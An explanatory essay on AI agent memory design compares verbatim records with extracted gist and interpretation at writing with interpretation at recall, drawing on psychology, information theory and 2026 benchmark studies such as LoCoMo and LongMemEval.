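# Gist or verbatim text in AI agent memory: whether to interpret at writing or at recall

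## What an AI agent stores and when it interprets it

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model and tools to carry out tasks, such as searching a mailbox or placing an order. Its memory is a store that it writes to and reads from across sessions. This store is separate from the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that ordinary use doesn't change. The designer has to decide what to store and how much of it to interpret beforehand. Interpreting a record means deciding what matters in it, whom and what it refers to, and what follows from it. Many systems have a model reduce each conversation to short facts or a summary, and keep only those. The alternative is to keep a fuller record and interpret it when a question arrives.

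### Why a model needs an outside memory

A language model works from its weights and its context window, which is the text it can take in at one time. When a session ends, the window empties, and nothing the user said has changed the weights. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets, losing everything it found out along the way, including the approaches it tried and abandoned. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says the same lack of state causes agents to become inconsistent over long tasks and repeat old reasoning errors.

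Pasting the whole history into the window every time worked badly in 2024. In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o chat histories of about 115,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It answered 60.6% of their questions correctly, against 87.0% when it saw only the sessions that held the evidence. Four open-weight models lost between 36% and 55% of their accuracy in the same comparison. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are a poor guide to how today's would do. The more lasting reason for a separate memory is that an agent's log grows with every session, and without some way of selecting from it, the model would have to process the whole log again for each request, however small.

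### From writing to reading

A purchasing manager might tell an agent, "If the Leeds supplier slips again, move us to Bolt, but check with Omar first." Bolt is another supplier and Omar is a colleague. Four stages determine what happens to the sentence.

The first stage is writing, in which the system stores the sentence in some form. Consolidation may follow at any later time, when the system merges or rewrites stored records into more general ones. For example, if the manager has sent the agent to Omar three times, the system might add a rule that Omar approves changes of supplier. Retrieval happens when a new request arrives and the system searches the store and fetches a few records. In the last stage, reading, the model receives those records and the request in its context window and works out an answer. Retrieval and reading together make up recall.

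Researchers divide this process into different stages. Wu and colleagues count three (indexing, retrieval and reading), while Ding and colleagues describe a longer cycle that also includes validation, updating, forgetting, auditing and rollback. Consolidation should be treated as a separate stage because it can lose details that were saved at writing. Ding and colleagues warn that it can delete the exact identifier or date needed for a later action, yet leave a summary that still scores well on overall tests of recall.

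Wu and colleagues also separate a record's key from its value. The search compares the key with the request, and the model then reads the value. The two can differ, so a system can search by short extracted facts and still give the model the original exchange.

### One sentence in five forms

Weeks later, the agent is about to reorder stock and must decide whether it may order from Bolt. The right answer is that it may do so only if the Leeds supplier has slipped again, and only after checking with Omar. The table lists five forms in which the agent might have stored the manager's sentence, and what each contributes to that answer.

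| Stored form | What the store holds | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim record | "If the Leeds supplier slips again, move us to Bolt, but check with Omar first." (manager, 3 March) | Both conditions, in the manager's words |
| Structured gist | Condition: Leeds supplier late again. Action: move orders to Bolt. Before acting: check with Omar. According to: manager. Date: 3 March | Both conditions, with "slips" already narrowed to lateness |
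| Extracted fact | User prefers Bolt | A misleading yes |
| Session summary | The manager discussed problems with the Leeds supplier and named Bolt as a fallback | Bolt's role as a fallback, but nothing about Omar |
| Embedding | A long list of numbers | No answer, but a way to find the text |

A verbatim record keeps an experience in its original words or as its original log entries. Gist is the content without the exact wording, and structured gist stores that content as linked parts that record who did what, when, and according to whom. The parts usually follow a schema, which is a fixed list of the kinds of things the memory may hold and the fields each must have. In extraction, a model picks out facts from an experience and stores them in its place. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts can be found. The system must also keep the text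 if it is to be read later.

None of the five forms can settle the matter alone. The agent must check delivery records to find out whether the Leeds supplier has slipped since March, and its messages may show whether anyone has spoken to Omar. It can at least work out what to look up from the verbatim record or the structured gist, whereas "user prefers Bolt" gives it no reason to look anything up.

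A more careful extraction might have produced the fact "user wants to switch to Bolt if the Leeds supplier slips again, after checking with Omar", which would serve about as well as the structured gist. The problem arose because the extracting model had to predict in March which parts of the sentence would matter, and a shorter fact seemed adequate.

The structured gist also has a weakness, because it can lose an ambiguity that matters later. If the Leeds supplier next delivers on time but sends half the order, a record containing only "late again" gives the agent no grounds for moving to Bolt. The manager's word "slips" might well cover a short delivery, and a model that reads the original sentence can at least notice the ambiguity and ask.

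In this example the verbatim record is also the source record, the earliest stored form. The system makes the other records, called derived records, from it. If "user prefers Bolt" is stored with its provenance, a link to where, when and from whom it came, a later reader can go back to the original sentence and correct the mistake, provided the sentence is still stored. Luo and colleagues sort stored forms by their distance from such an original. Logs in which each entry matches one run of the agent are the closest. Records that a model has criticised or corrected before storing them are further away, and general rules that a model has drawn from many similar runs are the furthest.

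### Where "gist" and "verbatim" come from

The terms "gist" and "verbatim" come from psychology. Fuzzy-trace theory, which Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed, holds that people store two records of an experience in parallel, a verbatim trace of surface details such as the exact words and a gist trace of the meaning. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, illustrate the difference with a list of trees. Someone reads *pine*, *oak* and *willow*, and a tester later asks whether *maple* was on the list. The verbatim trace lets the person reject *maple* because it preserves the actual words, but the gist trace ("a few trees") can lead them to say yes. The stored note "User prefers Bolt" goes wrong in much the same way, since it fits the topic but supports an answer that the original text does not. Verbatim traces also become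 inaccessible sooner than gist traces.

A classic experiment of the 1960s showed how quickly people can forget wording. Ninety-six people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each passage they heard a test sentence and said whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or changed. Some changes altered the meaning, while others altered only the form, for example by switching between active and passive voice. The test sentence came either straight after the original or after another 80 or 160 syllables of the passage. When it came straight after, people did well on every kind of sentence. After the longer gaps, they still did well on changes of meaning but were close to guessing on changes of grammatical form.

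Later work has qualified this result but not overturned it. In *Incidental verbatim memory for language*, Gurevich, Johnson and Goldberg (2010) used 300-word texts and gave no warning of a test, yet people recognised and recalled full sentences at rates above chance. Six days later, participants who described scenes reproduced sentences they had heard before, without being asked to recall any. In *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, Kuhbandner (2020) had 41 students read 32 pages of a book. The students then saw two versions of each page, one with a single word replaced by a synonym, and chose the one they had read. After a correction for guessing, they remembered 20.9% of the tested words immediately and 7.2% a week later, though the second figure was not reliably above chance. Some memory for wording probably lasts, but most of it is lost.

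The analogy with human memory only partly holds for an agent. Text on a disk does not fade, and its wording is lost only if a designer lets the system drop it. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people form gist alongside the verbatim trace, whereas a model normally computes an agent's gist from the text. *From Verbatim to Gist* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the theory as the basis of a memory for agents that watch long videos, but its system distils gist from the detail, layer by layer. The system keeps links from each general concept back to the episodes behind it. It searches the concepts first and goes down to the images only while the answer remains uncertain. This is sensible engineering, but the theory provides terms for the design more than evidence for it.

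### Wording and timing

Whether a system keeps the wording and when it fixes the meaning are separate choices, though discussions of agent memory often conflate them. A system can keep every word and still fix the meaning early. It might archive the manager's sentence, file "user prefers Bolt" beside it, and answer every question from that stored fact. An auditor could then trace the error using the archived sentence, but the agent would keep ordering from Bolt. A system can also discard the wording and leave much of the interpretation until recall. The structured gist in the table omits the manager's words but still states the condition, and the agent works out at recall whether events have met it.

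The disputed claim is that an agent should keep a fuller record of what happened and leave its interpretation to recall. In *The Dynamic Gist-Based Memory Model (DGMM)*, Dorsey and Huggins (2026) argue that meaning fixed at storage can't be reinterpreted later from a different standpoint, so abstraction should be "the work of recall and interpretation, not of storage". Nobody knows at writing what the later question will be, and no processing can restore what a record has dropped. But Dorsey and Huggins would store structured gist rather than the original wording, which already requires some interpretation at writing. To store the gist of the instruction, the system must decide that "slips" means lateness, that "us" means the whole firm, and that the check with Omar is a requirement and not a courtesy. It can still wait until recall to judge what the instruction implies for a particular order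 on a particular day.

### The two usual benchmarks

Much of the evidence on these choices comes from two sets of test questions. Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced one of them, LoCoMo, in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). It is a collection of long dialogues between pairs of invented people, which language models generated and human annotators checked and edited. Four kinds of question ask for a fact from one session, facts combined from several, times and sequences, or an answer that also needs general knowledge. A fifth kind contains a false premise. Maharana and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, but newer work such as *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) uses a separate language model to mark each answer right or wrong.

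LongMemEval, from Wu and colleagues, has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. Each history is about 115,000 tokens long in LongMemEval-S and about 1.5 million in LongMemEval-M. The questions test whether a system can find a detail, combine information from several sessions, reason about time, detect that a fact has changed, and decline to answer when the history does not contain the answer. GPT-4o judges the answers, and its judgments matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

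LongMemEval is a better test of when to interpret text, because its users often mention facts in passing. For example, a user might reveal that they bought a car only by asking for help with car insurance. A system that extracts facts at writing has to guess at that point that the car might matter later.

LoCoMo scores need more caution. The version in common use has only 10 conversations, which average about 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens each, according to *AMA* (2026). Of the 1,540 questions that *AMA* uses, 841 are about a single fact. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reports that the full set has 1,986 questions. Evaluations usually leave out the 446 with false premises, where a memory system that tends to give a plausible yes is most likely to fail. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) found errors in the reference answers to 99 of the 1,540 questions (6.4%) and reported that the judging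 model accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. This is one company's audit, but if it is even roughly right, a lead of two or three points on LoCoMo means very little. penfieldlabs also objects that each LongMemEval-S history fits in a current model's context window, so a system can do well on it with almost no memory.

Both benchmarks focus heavily on facts about people's lives. Neither has a category for standing instructions with conditions, like the manager's sentence about Bolt, where a misreading leads to a wrong order, not just a wrong answer.

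## What cannot be recovered once meaning is fixed at writing

The case for keeping a fuller record is that an agent stores an experience before anyone has asked the question it will help to answer, so the stored version can be based only on the experience. At recall, the model has only that version and the question. Two different conversations could leave the same note. "User prefers Bolt" could have come from the manager's conditional instruction or from a flat statement that Bolt is the better supplier. A model reading the note has no basis for answering differently in the two cases, so if the right answers differ, it must get one of them wrong at least some of the time, however capable it is.

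Dorsey and Huggins, who would leave abstraction until recall, apply the point to missing circumstances as well as missing words. In their view, a concept stored without its time and context is already an interpretation.

### Three decisions made at writing

Supporters of early extraction accept much of this. In *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) present xmemory, a memory system that does most of its interpretation at writing. They say extraction requires "irreversible choices" about which entities exist, which fields apply, which values are correct and what is irrelevant. Most of these choices concern relevance, reference or generality, and each kind can lead to different errors.

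The most familiar loss is of details that seemed irrelevant when the summary was written. Early in a long programming session, a user says, "Please use type hints everywhere." (Type hints are notes in code that state what kind of data it expects.) A summary shortens this to "the user prefers type hints". An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, points out that the summary has lost "everywhere". If the agent later writes a throwaway test script, the original instruction covers it, but the summary doesn't make clear whether the script needs type hints. The lost word probably looked like only emphasis at the time. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, describe a worse case, in which a summary omits a constraint that the user set at the start. The agent continues with no sign that anything is missing, and later work builds on the omission.

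A system can also keep every relevant part but mistake what a name refers to. Suppose the manager's firm has two Omars, one in finance and one in quality control. The manager means the one in quality control, but the system replaces "Omar" with the staff number of the one in finance, because the manager emailed him that morning. The record is now wrong, though more precise than the original sentence. A model that reads the original sentence months later may also pick the wrong Omar, but the wording at least leaves both possibilities open. Petrov and colleagues note that a reading error affects one answer, whereas a writing error spreads into later answers and records.

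However, a system that interprets text at writing can ask the manager which Omar to check with, and it still has the context to interpret "tomorrow" or "the new one". Verbatim text stored without its date and speaker can be as hard to interpret later as a bad summary.

The last decision is what general claim an episode supports. The rule that Omar approves changes of supplier rested on three occasions, and perhaps he was only covering for a colleague on leave. The agent could check this by comparing the dates of the three episodes with the leave calendar, but only if it had stored the episodes and not just the rule. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, warn that an over-generalised rule, once stored, biases every future retrieval. Here the agent would keep asking Omar, and each reply would look like more support for the rule.

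### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a theorem that covers all three cases. Let X be the history, Z the version that the system computes from it and stores, and A the correct answer to a later question. The mutual information I(A;X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about A. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. I(A;Z) is the same quantity for the stored version. The data processing inequality is

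I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;X)

No computation on the history X can produce a stored version Z with more information about the answer than X contains. The theorem assumes that Z comes from X alone, so if the system asks the manager which Omar to check with and stores the reply, X has to include that reply.

The stored version is as informative as the original text when it has lost nothing that bears on the answer. A one-line note can therefore be as good as a hundred pages for one question but useless for another.

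The inequality also applies to every later rewrite, so a summary of a summary can have no more information about the answer than the first summary had. Colaco and Lahjouji had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, read a long document containing twelve facts. It recalled about 95% of them when it could search an archive of the text, but only 33% to 56% when it repeatedly overwrote its memory with a new summary. A stronger model would write better summaries, but it could not recover a fact that an earlier summary had left out.

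### A worked example

A conversation about Bolt answers four yes/no questions: whether it delivers on Saturdays, accepts returns, charges for pallets and requires a deposit. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and is independent of the others. The stored note keeps only the answers about Saturdays and returns.

The model always answers correctly about the two kept details, but it can only guess at the other two, and it will be right half the time. The table gives the best possible results when each question is about one of the four details chosen at random, and when nine in ten questions are about the kept details.

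| | Any of the four at random | Nine in ten about kept details |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the source | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy from the note | ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75% | 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95% |
| Information about the answer, from the source | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information about the answer, from the note | 0.5 bits | 0.9 bits |

The same note scores poorly in one column and well in the other only because the writer predicted the second set of questions better. Even in the better column, a question about the deposit has only a 50% chance of being answered correctly. *MemRefine* (2026) treats compression as a hedge against the worst question that might arrive, since the questions can't be known in advance. By that standard, the note scores 50% in both columns. The average score is a reasonable guide when mistakes do little harm, but a bad one if the rare question is about an allergy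 or a spending limit.

In the example, a writer who knew the question could store the answer in one bit, while a writer who did not would need all four bits to be sure of having it. Colaco and Lahjouji put the extra storage at H(Q), the uncertainty about which question will come, and call it the "precise price". With four equally likely questions, H(Q) is two bits, but the gap here is three, so their formula is better taken as a rule of thumb.

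Details in ordinary conversation are usually related, so a capable model can fill many gaps from context. If the note recorded that Bolt demands full payment in advance, a model could guess fairly safely about the deposit. The example therefore overstates how much is lost in ordinary conversation.

### Embeddings and the need for source text

An embedding also fixes an interpretation, because the model that computes it determines which texts count as similar. Google's *Embeddings*, the documentation for its Gemini embedding models, lists different settings for purposes such as classification, clustering and document search. A developer who embeds stored texts for classification has to embed later queries the same way. The current model accepts at most 8,192 tokens and silently cuts off the rest, so the end of a long log may have no effect on whether a search finds it.

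Embeddings from different models are not comparable. Google tells developers moving from its older model to its newer one that they must re-embed all their existing data, which requires the source text. A store that has kept only the old embeddings cannot do this. A store that has kept extracted facts can re-embed those, but not the conversations behind them.

A short-term alternative to re-embedding is to train a small converter that translates the new model's queries into the old model's numbers, so that the old index keeps working. Vejendla (2025) reports in *Drift-Adapter* that such a converter preserved 95% to 99% of the search quality of a full re-embedding. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Bill Falls* that the proper comparison is with keeping the old model. In one upgrade they tested, the new model raised the share of relevant passages found in the top ten results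 from 83.4% to 88.1%. A converter would have had to preserve 94.7% of the new model's score to match the old model, and the best of five kinds preserved 64%. Across all their tests, converters beat the old model only when both models came from the same family, and then by too little to count as an improvement.

A converter changes only the query. The stored embeddings still contain whatever the old model encoded, so getting the full benefit of the new model requires re-encoding the original text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that if an old index is ever to be retired, reusing it only postpones re-encoding every document.

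### Model weights

Some systems store experience by training the model on it. This lies outside agent memory as defined here, but it is another way to fix an interpretation. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle". The model can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" but will generally fail on "Who taught Aristotle?", even though it answers the second question easily when the sentence is in its context window.

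To test this, they trained models from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities and left out the reversed form of 200 facts. The models recalled the facts they had seen and could reverse a fact given in their context, but they scored close to zero on the missing reversals. Models that also received the relevant training text with the question did very well.

The models in this case could still recall the original fact, but training had stored it in a form that served one kind of question. The remedy was easier than it would be in practice, because the experimenters always included the right text among those supplied. When they left out training examples that showed a fact and its reversal together, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12%, even with the right text supplied. In a maze task, retrieval helped but left performance far from perfect. The experiments are good evidence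 for keeping the original episodes, but they did not test how hard it is to find the right one.

### What a limited reader can use

The data processing inequality measures what an ideal reader with unlimited computation could learn from a record. Real models fall well short of that, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that allows for it. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the reader. Hᵥ(A) is the lowest average error that any of them can achieve in predicting A without the record, with heavier penalties for confident mistakes, and Hᵥ(A|X) is the lowest they can achieve with it. The usable information is the difference:

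Iᵥ(X→A) = Hᵥ(A) − Hᵥ(A|X)

Processing can increase the amount of information a given model can use. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computation could decode it, so in the ordinary sense it contains as much information as the plain text. But a language model can predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) makes the same point about learned representations, which cannot contain more information than the input but can contain more that a given model can use.

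A long chat history is a milder case of the same problem. GPT-4o did far better on LongMemEval when it saw only the sessions that held the evidence than when it saw the full history. According to *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), writing too little to a store weakens continuity, and writing too much buries the useful records in noise. Extracted records can also outperform the original text. In one of An's tests, every planted fact fitted a category in the extraction schema, and each question combined two or three facts. The system that extracted facts passed 81.0% of the questions, against 24.5% to 55.5% for systems that stored passages of the original text.

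These results show that a model may need help with a long record, but that help can come at recall instead of at writing. An also had GPT-4o answer LongMemEval-S questions from passages of the original text retrieved for each question. It got 67.4% right, compared with the 60.6% reported for the whole history, though different models judged the two sets of answers. Making information more usable is a good reason to create derived records, but a system can store them beside the source, so it is a weak reason to delete the source.

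The inequality also does not indicate how often a dropped detail will matter. Most greetings and false starts will never bear on a question, so losing them does no harm. How much real systems lose by extraction has to be measured.

### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

Petrov and colleagues use the inequality to support deciding more at writing. If the system cannot recover what it drops, they argue, its designers should declare in advance which facts it must keep. They favour a schema with required fields, so that a missing value triggers an error. In their example, a user says the team tried Postgres, found its latency too high and switched to Redis for the session store. The schema makes the system record Redis as active and Postgres as rejected, so a later question about the current database needs only a simple lookup. However, the three required fields (component, database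 and status) do not include the reason, so the system cannot use the record to explain why the team gave up Postgres. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that a schema must match the questions people intend to ask.

*Storage Is Not Memory* (Adler and Zehavi, 2026) states the same premise in words and concludes that a system should keep events verbatim and put its effort into retrieval. Adler and Zehavi took 357 LoCoMo questions that an early version of their system, True Memory, had answered wrongly, and gave the same model the full conversation. It then answered 92% of them correctly. The search had missed text that was stored, a fault engineers can repair later.

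Yet True Memory also filters messages for relevance at writing. In normal use, it scores each incoming message and discards those below a threshold. Adler and Zehavi give "ok" as an example of noise, but if the agent has just asked whether to order from Bolt, "ok" is the manager's approval. Adler and Zehavi switched the filter off for their benchmarks, so the published scores do not reflect any effect of discarding such messages.

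Both conclusions depend on more than the inequality. The argument for schemas also assumes that designers can predict the questions, and the argument for verbatim storage assumes that an agent can find the right passage and read it correctly each time. A system that keeps the source alongside the schema depends less on either assumption. If someone asks why the team rejected Postgres, the system can search the conversation for the reason if the schema didn't record it.

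## Measuring what extraction discards

To measure what extraction loses, An built one pipeline and changed only the stored form. Comparing two finished memory products is a poor way to measure this loss, because they usually also differ in search method, answering model and judge.

### One pipeline, two stored forms

For one version of the store, An cut each transcript into overlapping chunks of 512 characters, with turn numbers and session dates included, without using a model. For the other, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini read the conversation 40 turns at a time and wrote records that An calls artifacts. Each artifact has a type (such as decision, event or relationship), a short statement of the fact and a supporting quotation. The model then reread each batch to look for facts it had missed. This is a fairly generous form of extraction, since the quotations keep some of the original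 wording.

The two versions shared everything else. A search that combined embeddings with keyword matching picked 30 candidates. A reranker, a model that scores each candidate against the question, then reordered them, and GPT-4o answered from the top 15. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer right or wrong, and it agreed with a human annotator on 95 of 100 sampled answers. The table gives the share of questions that each version got right. For unanswerable questions, the right response is to decline.

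| Questions | Chunks | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, main set (699) | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| Combining facts (282) | 35.5% | 22.3% |
| Times and sequences (321) | 50.2% | 31.2% |
| General knowledge needed (96) | 47.9% | 34.4% |
| LoCoMo, single facts (841) | 82.6% | 49.3% |
| LoCoMo, unanswerable (446) | 6.5% | 15.0% |
| LongMemEval-S, all (500) | 67.4% | 45.4% |
| Finding a detail (150) | 84.7% | 50.7% |
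| Several sessions (121) | 62.8% | 34.7% |
| Changed facts (72) | 77.8% | 69.4% |
| Times (127) | 50.4% | 36.2% |
| Unanswerable (30) | 46.7% | 43.3% |

In the main LoCoMo set, 154 questions were answered correctly only with chunks and 43 only with artifacts. The difference of 111 questions makes up the 15.9-point gap, which is too large for LoCoMo's faulty reference answers to explain easily. Chunks did better on every kind of answerable question. Their lead was smallest, and not statistically significant, on questions about facts that had changed, where one would expect extraction to help most.

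Keeping the wording was not enough by itself. In another test, An ran a plain embedding search over chunks of the same size but without the session dates. It scored 27.6% on the main LoCoMo set, about the same as the artifacts. It scored 14.0% on questions about time, less than half the artifacts' score, but beat them on the other two kinds. This system also fetched fewer chunks and had no reranker, so the missing dates may not account for the whole difference.

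### Testing other explanations

Chunks are longer than artifacts, so GPT-4o received about 2,100 tokens when it answered from 15 chunks and about 1,200 when it answered from artifacts. To offset this, An gave it up to 60 artifacts, but the score rose only to 29.2%. Removing the overlap between chunks lowered their score by about a point. The gap between chunks and artifacts was 14.3 points with search by embeddings alone, and 14.7 points with extraction once per session instead of every 40 turns.

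A chunk also keeps neighbouring sentences together, which may help whether or not the wording survives. To separate the two effects, An stored verbatim pieces of at most 160 characters, close to the size of an artifact, and had GPT-4o-mini answer. Chunks scored 42.8% and artifacts 26.5%. The short verbatim pieces scored 36.2% when the model received as much text as it did with chunks. The smaller size therefore explains about 6.6 points of the 16.3-point gap between chunks and artifacts, and lost content probably explains most of the rest.

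Changing the models did not remove the gap. On three of the conversations, using GPT-4o as the extractor made almost no difference. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and Claude Haiku 4.5 extracting, both stores improved, but the gap widened to 20.7 points (53.9% against 33.2%). The gap was 13 to 17 points with each of seven judging models from five companies. However, all the answering and extracting models are well behind the best models of late 2026, and a current model might write more complete artifacts.

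An also tested the official version of Mem0, a widely used system that extracts facts. When GPT-4o both extracted the facts and answered the questions, Mem0 scored 54.7% on the 1,540 answerable LoCoMo questions, compared with 69.9% for chunks. More than half of the difference came from questions about time, on which Mem0 scored 19.3% and chunks 59.2%. On questions that combine facts, the two scored almost the same.

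The loss was smaller, at 4.6 points, in a simpler pipeline that An built for the Mem0 test. That pipeline had no reranker and used a different embedding model, and in it the artifacts scored 42.5% and the chunks 47.1%. Extraction is therefore likely to reduce accuracy on conversations like these, but not necessarily by 16 points.

### Keeping both forms and deleting words

An then stored chunks and artifacts together. This combined store scored 42.5% on LoCoMo, against 43.9% for chunks alone, and 64.6% against 67.4% on LongMemEval-S. Neither difference was statistically significant, though that doesn't prove the stores are equally good. Most of the damage appears to have come from replacing the text, since adding artifacts to it did little harm. But the artifacts did not raise accuracy either. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) reports that extracted facts make the right memory easier to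 find, even though they lose details such as the word "trans" from a dialogue. If An's pipeline had this benefit, it did not show up in the answers.

In another experiment, An deleted a random share of the tokens in every chunk. Accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 43.9% to 35.5% with 80% of the tokens left, 23.9% with 60%, 14.6% with 40% and 9.0% with 20%. Random deletion is a crude stand-in for extraction, which is meant to keep what matters. An therefore repeated the test with the compressor from the SeCom memory system, which chooses the tokens to remove. Keeping 75% of the text lowered accuracy only from 47.4% to 46.9%, but keeping 50% lowered it to 36.9%. A selective method can evidently drop a fair amount of text with almost no loss of accuracy before it removes words that the questions need.

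### Where the missing answers went

To find out why artifacts failed, An looked at the 147 LoCoMo questions that the chunk version answered correctly and the version with up to 60 artifacts got wrong. For 58 of them, a single turn of the conversation contains the words of the reference answer, so An could search the artifacts for the same words.

For 17 of the 58 questions (29.3%), no artifact contained the answer, so the extractor had permanently lost it. For another 23 (39.7%), the relevant words survived only in a context field, into which the system had copied some of the surrounding conversation. For example, no artifact stated that Caroline, one of LoCoMo's invented speakers, is single, but the copied text preserved that fact. A second pass over the stored text could recover such facts. For the remaining 18 (31.0%), the extractor had recorded the fact, but the system failed to find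 or use it.

Word matching can miss an answer that an artifact states in other terms, so An had a model judge whether any single record was enough to answer the question. The judge accepted the original evidence as sufficient for 42 of the 58 questions. For those 42, it found a sufficient artifact for 2, sufficient raw context for 11, and nothing sufficient for 29. This test is stricter than word matching because it requires one record to contain the whole answer and considers only the closest matches. The share of answers lost at writing is probably between the two estimates, 29% and 69%.

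The extractor tended to miss implied facts, feelings, casual dates such as "last Tuesday", and negations or constraints. It sometimes recorded that someone wanted something when they had said they did not. For an agent that places orders, that error is much more serious than forgetting a hobby. However, the analysis covers only questions that chunks answered correctly, so it excludes cases where artifacts avoided a mistake that chunks made.

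### Where extraction did better

The model declined more of LoCoMo's unanswerable questions when given artifacts than when given verbatim chunks, though it did badly with both (15.0% against 6.5%). A verbatim store often returns a passage related to the false premise, and the model treats it as an answer. A sparser store is more likely to return nothing usable. Adding artifacts to the chunks recovered only part of this advantage. An also had GPT-4o-mini check whether the retrieved text contained the answer before replying. This raised correct refusals from 10.8% to 59.4%, but accuracy on the main question set fell from 44.6% to 25.6%. A stronger model might check more accurately.

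Extraction also did well when the facts fitted the schema. In the synthetic test described earlier, artifacts passed 81.0% of the questions, compared with about 25% for An's two chunk pipelines. With the same model answering, the best result from verbatim text was 63.0%, from a plain search over chunks twice the usual size. With GPT-4o answering, the best plain search reached 70.5%. These results support using a schema when designers know what kinds of facts to expect, as with an order form. Verbatim text did better on LoCoMo's questions that combine facts, so extraction's advantage did not carry over to open conversation.

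The two methods differed less in cost per correct answer than in accuracy. Answering the 699 questions cost $3.84 with chunks and $2.33 with artifacts, including $0.13 for extraction. Because chunks gave more correct answers, the cost per 1,000 correct answers was $12.5 with chunks and $11.9 with artifacts. Extraction is paid for only once, so at these prices it would pay for itself after roughly 55 questions across the ten conversations, or about 1,000 with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini answering. Cost per correct answer leaves out the harm done by wrong answers, which could easily exceed the price of the tokens.

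### Other comparisons from 2026

A second study of LoCoMo found a smaller loss. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested three stored forms with three search methods, using GPT-5-mini throughout except for reranking. With the best search method, verbatim chunks scored 81.1%, extracted facts 77.3% and session summaries 73.3%. The 3.8-point gap between chunks and facts is close to that in An's simpler pipeline. With keyword search alone, summaries scored highest at 62.7%, followed by chunks at 59.2% and facts at 49.4%.

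Yuan and colleagues conclude that search matters much more than the stored form, whose effect they put at 3 to 8 points, but their results show a spread of 13 points under keyword search. They also count an answer missing from the store as a retrieval failure, so their finding that most failures occur at retrieval is weak evidence that writing does little harm.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, separated the accuracy lost at writing from the accuracy lost at retrieval. They gave two small open-weight models 48 synthetic histories whose answers were random codes, which a model could not guess. When a model condensed the history into notes, 80% of the shortfall in accuracy arose at writing, whereas with chunks, 81% arose at retrieval. Repairing the notes by rewriting them from the notes alone did not restore 90% of the performance of freshly written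 notes in any of the 48 cases. Rebuilding them from the raw history reached that level in 34 of the 48 cases when Goyal and Ray tested one direction of the model change.

Both studies support keeping the source, but neither shows that storing it in chunks is the best memory for every task. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, tested 12 systems on 11 datasets, and no design was best on all of them. Zep, which builds a graph of dated facts, had the highest judged accuracy on LongMemEval. MemOS, which combines several forms of storage, gave the most exact answers on LoCoMo. In a set of database tasks, giving the model its full history produced the most exact matches, while MemoChat, which organises conversations by topic, completed the most tasks.

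Structure helped most with facts that had changed. On questions about these, Zep's answers contained the correct wording 44.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% for both the full history and a plain search over chunks. Zhou and colleagues also found that plain search did much worse as the evidence got older. But as An points out, Zep keeps the original episodes beneath its graph, so its success doesn't support discarding them. Zep was also slow, taking about 155 seconds per query, including the time spent building the memory. LightMem, a much simpler system, took under 4 seconds but gave worse answers.

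Zhou and colleagues then tested individual systems with different forms of stored memory. The table shows LightMem's scores for word overlap with the reference answer, where 100 is a perfect match. All three versions of LightMem stored only the user's side of the conversation.

| What LightMem stored | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 38.9 | 31.4 |
| Messages with redundant words removed | 38.6 | 19.1 |
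| Summaries | 15.6 | 17.4 |

Light compression barely affected scores on LoCoMo but hurt them on LongMemEval, so a designer who tested only on LoCoMo would have missed the problem. In MemOS, a more elaborate extraction setting cut the LoCoMo score from 40.8 to 5.0 but raised the LongMemEval score from 26.1 to 30.2. The steep drop on LoCoMo may partly reflect a poor fit between the setting and the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping context when writing memories and filtering it later.

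Tool use raises different problems because the agent's record consists of commands and their results. In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, Li and Tao (2026) let agents attempt a task several times and gave them information from earlier attempts. Some agents saw the raw actions and results of alternatives they had just tried at the same step. Others received a reflection, which is a lesson a model writes about a whole attempt, or a list of extracted facts, such as the tables in a database.

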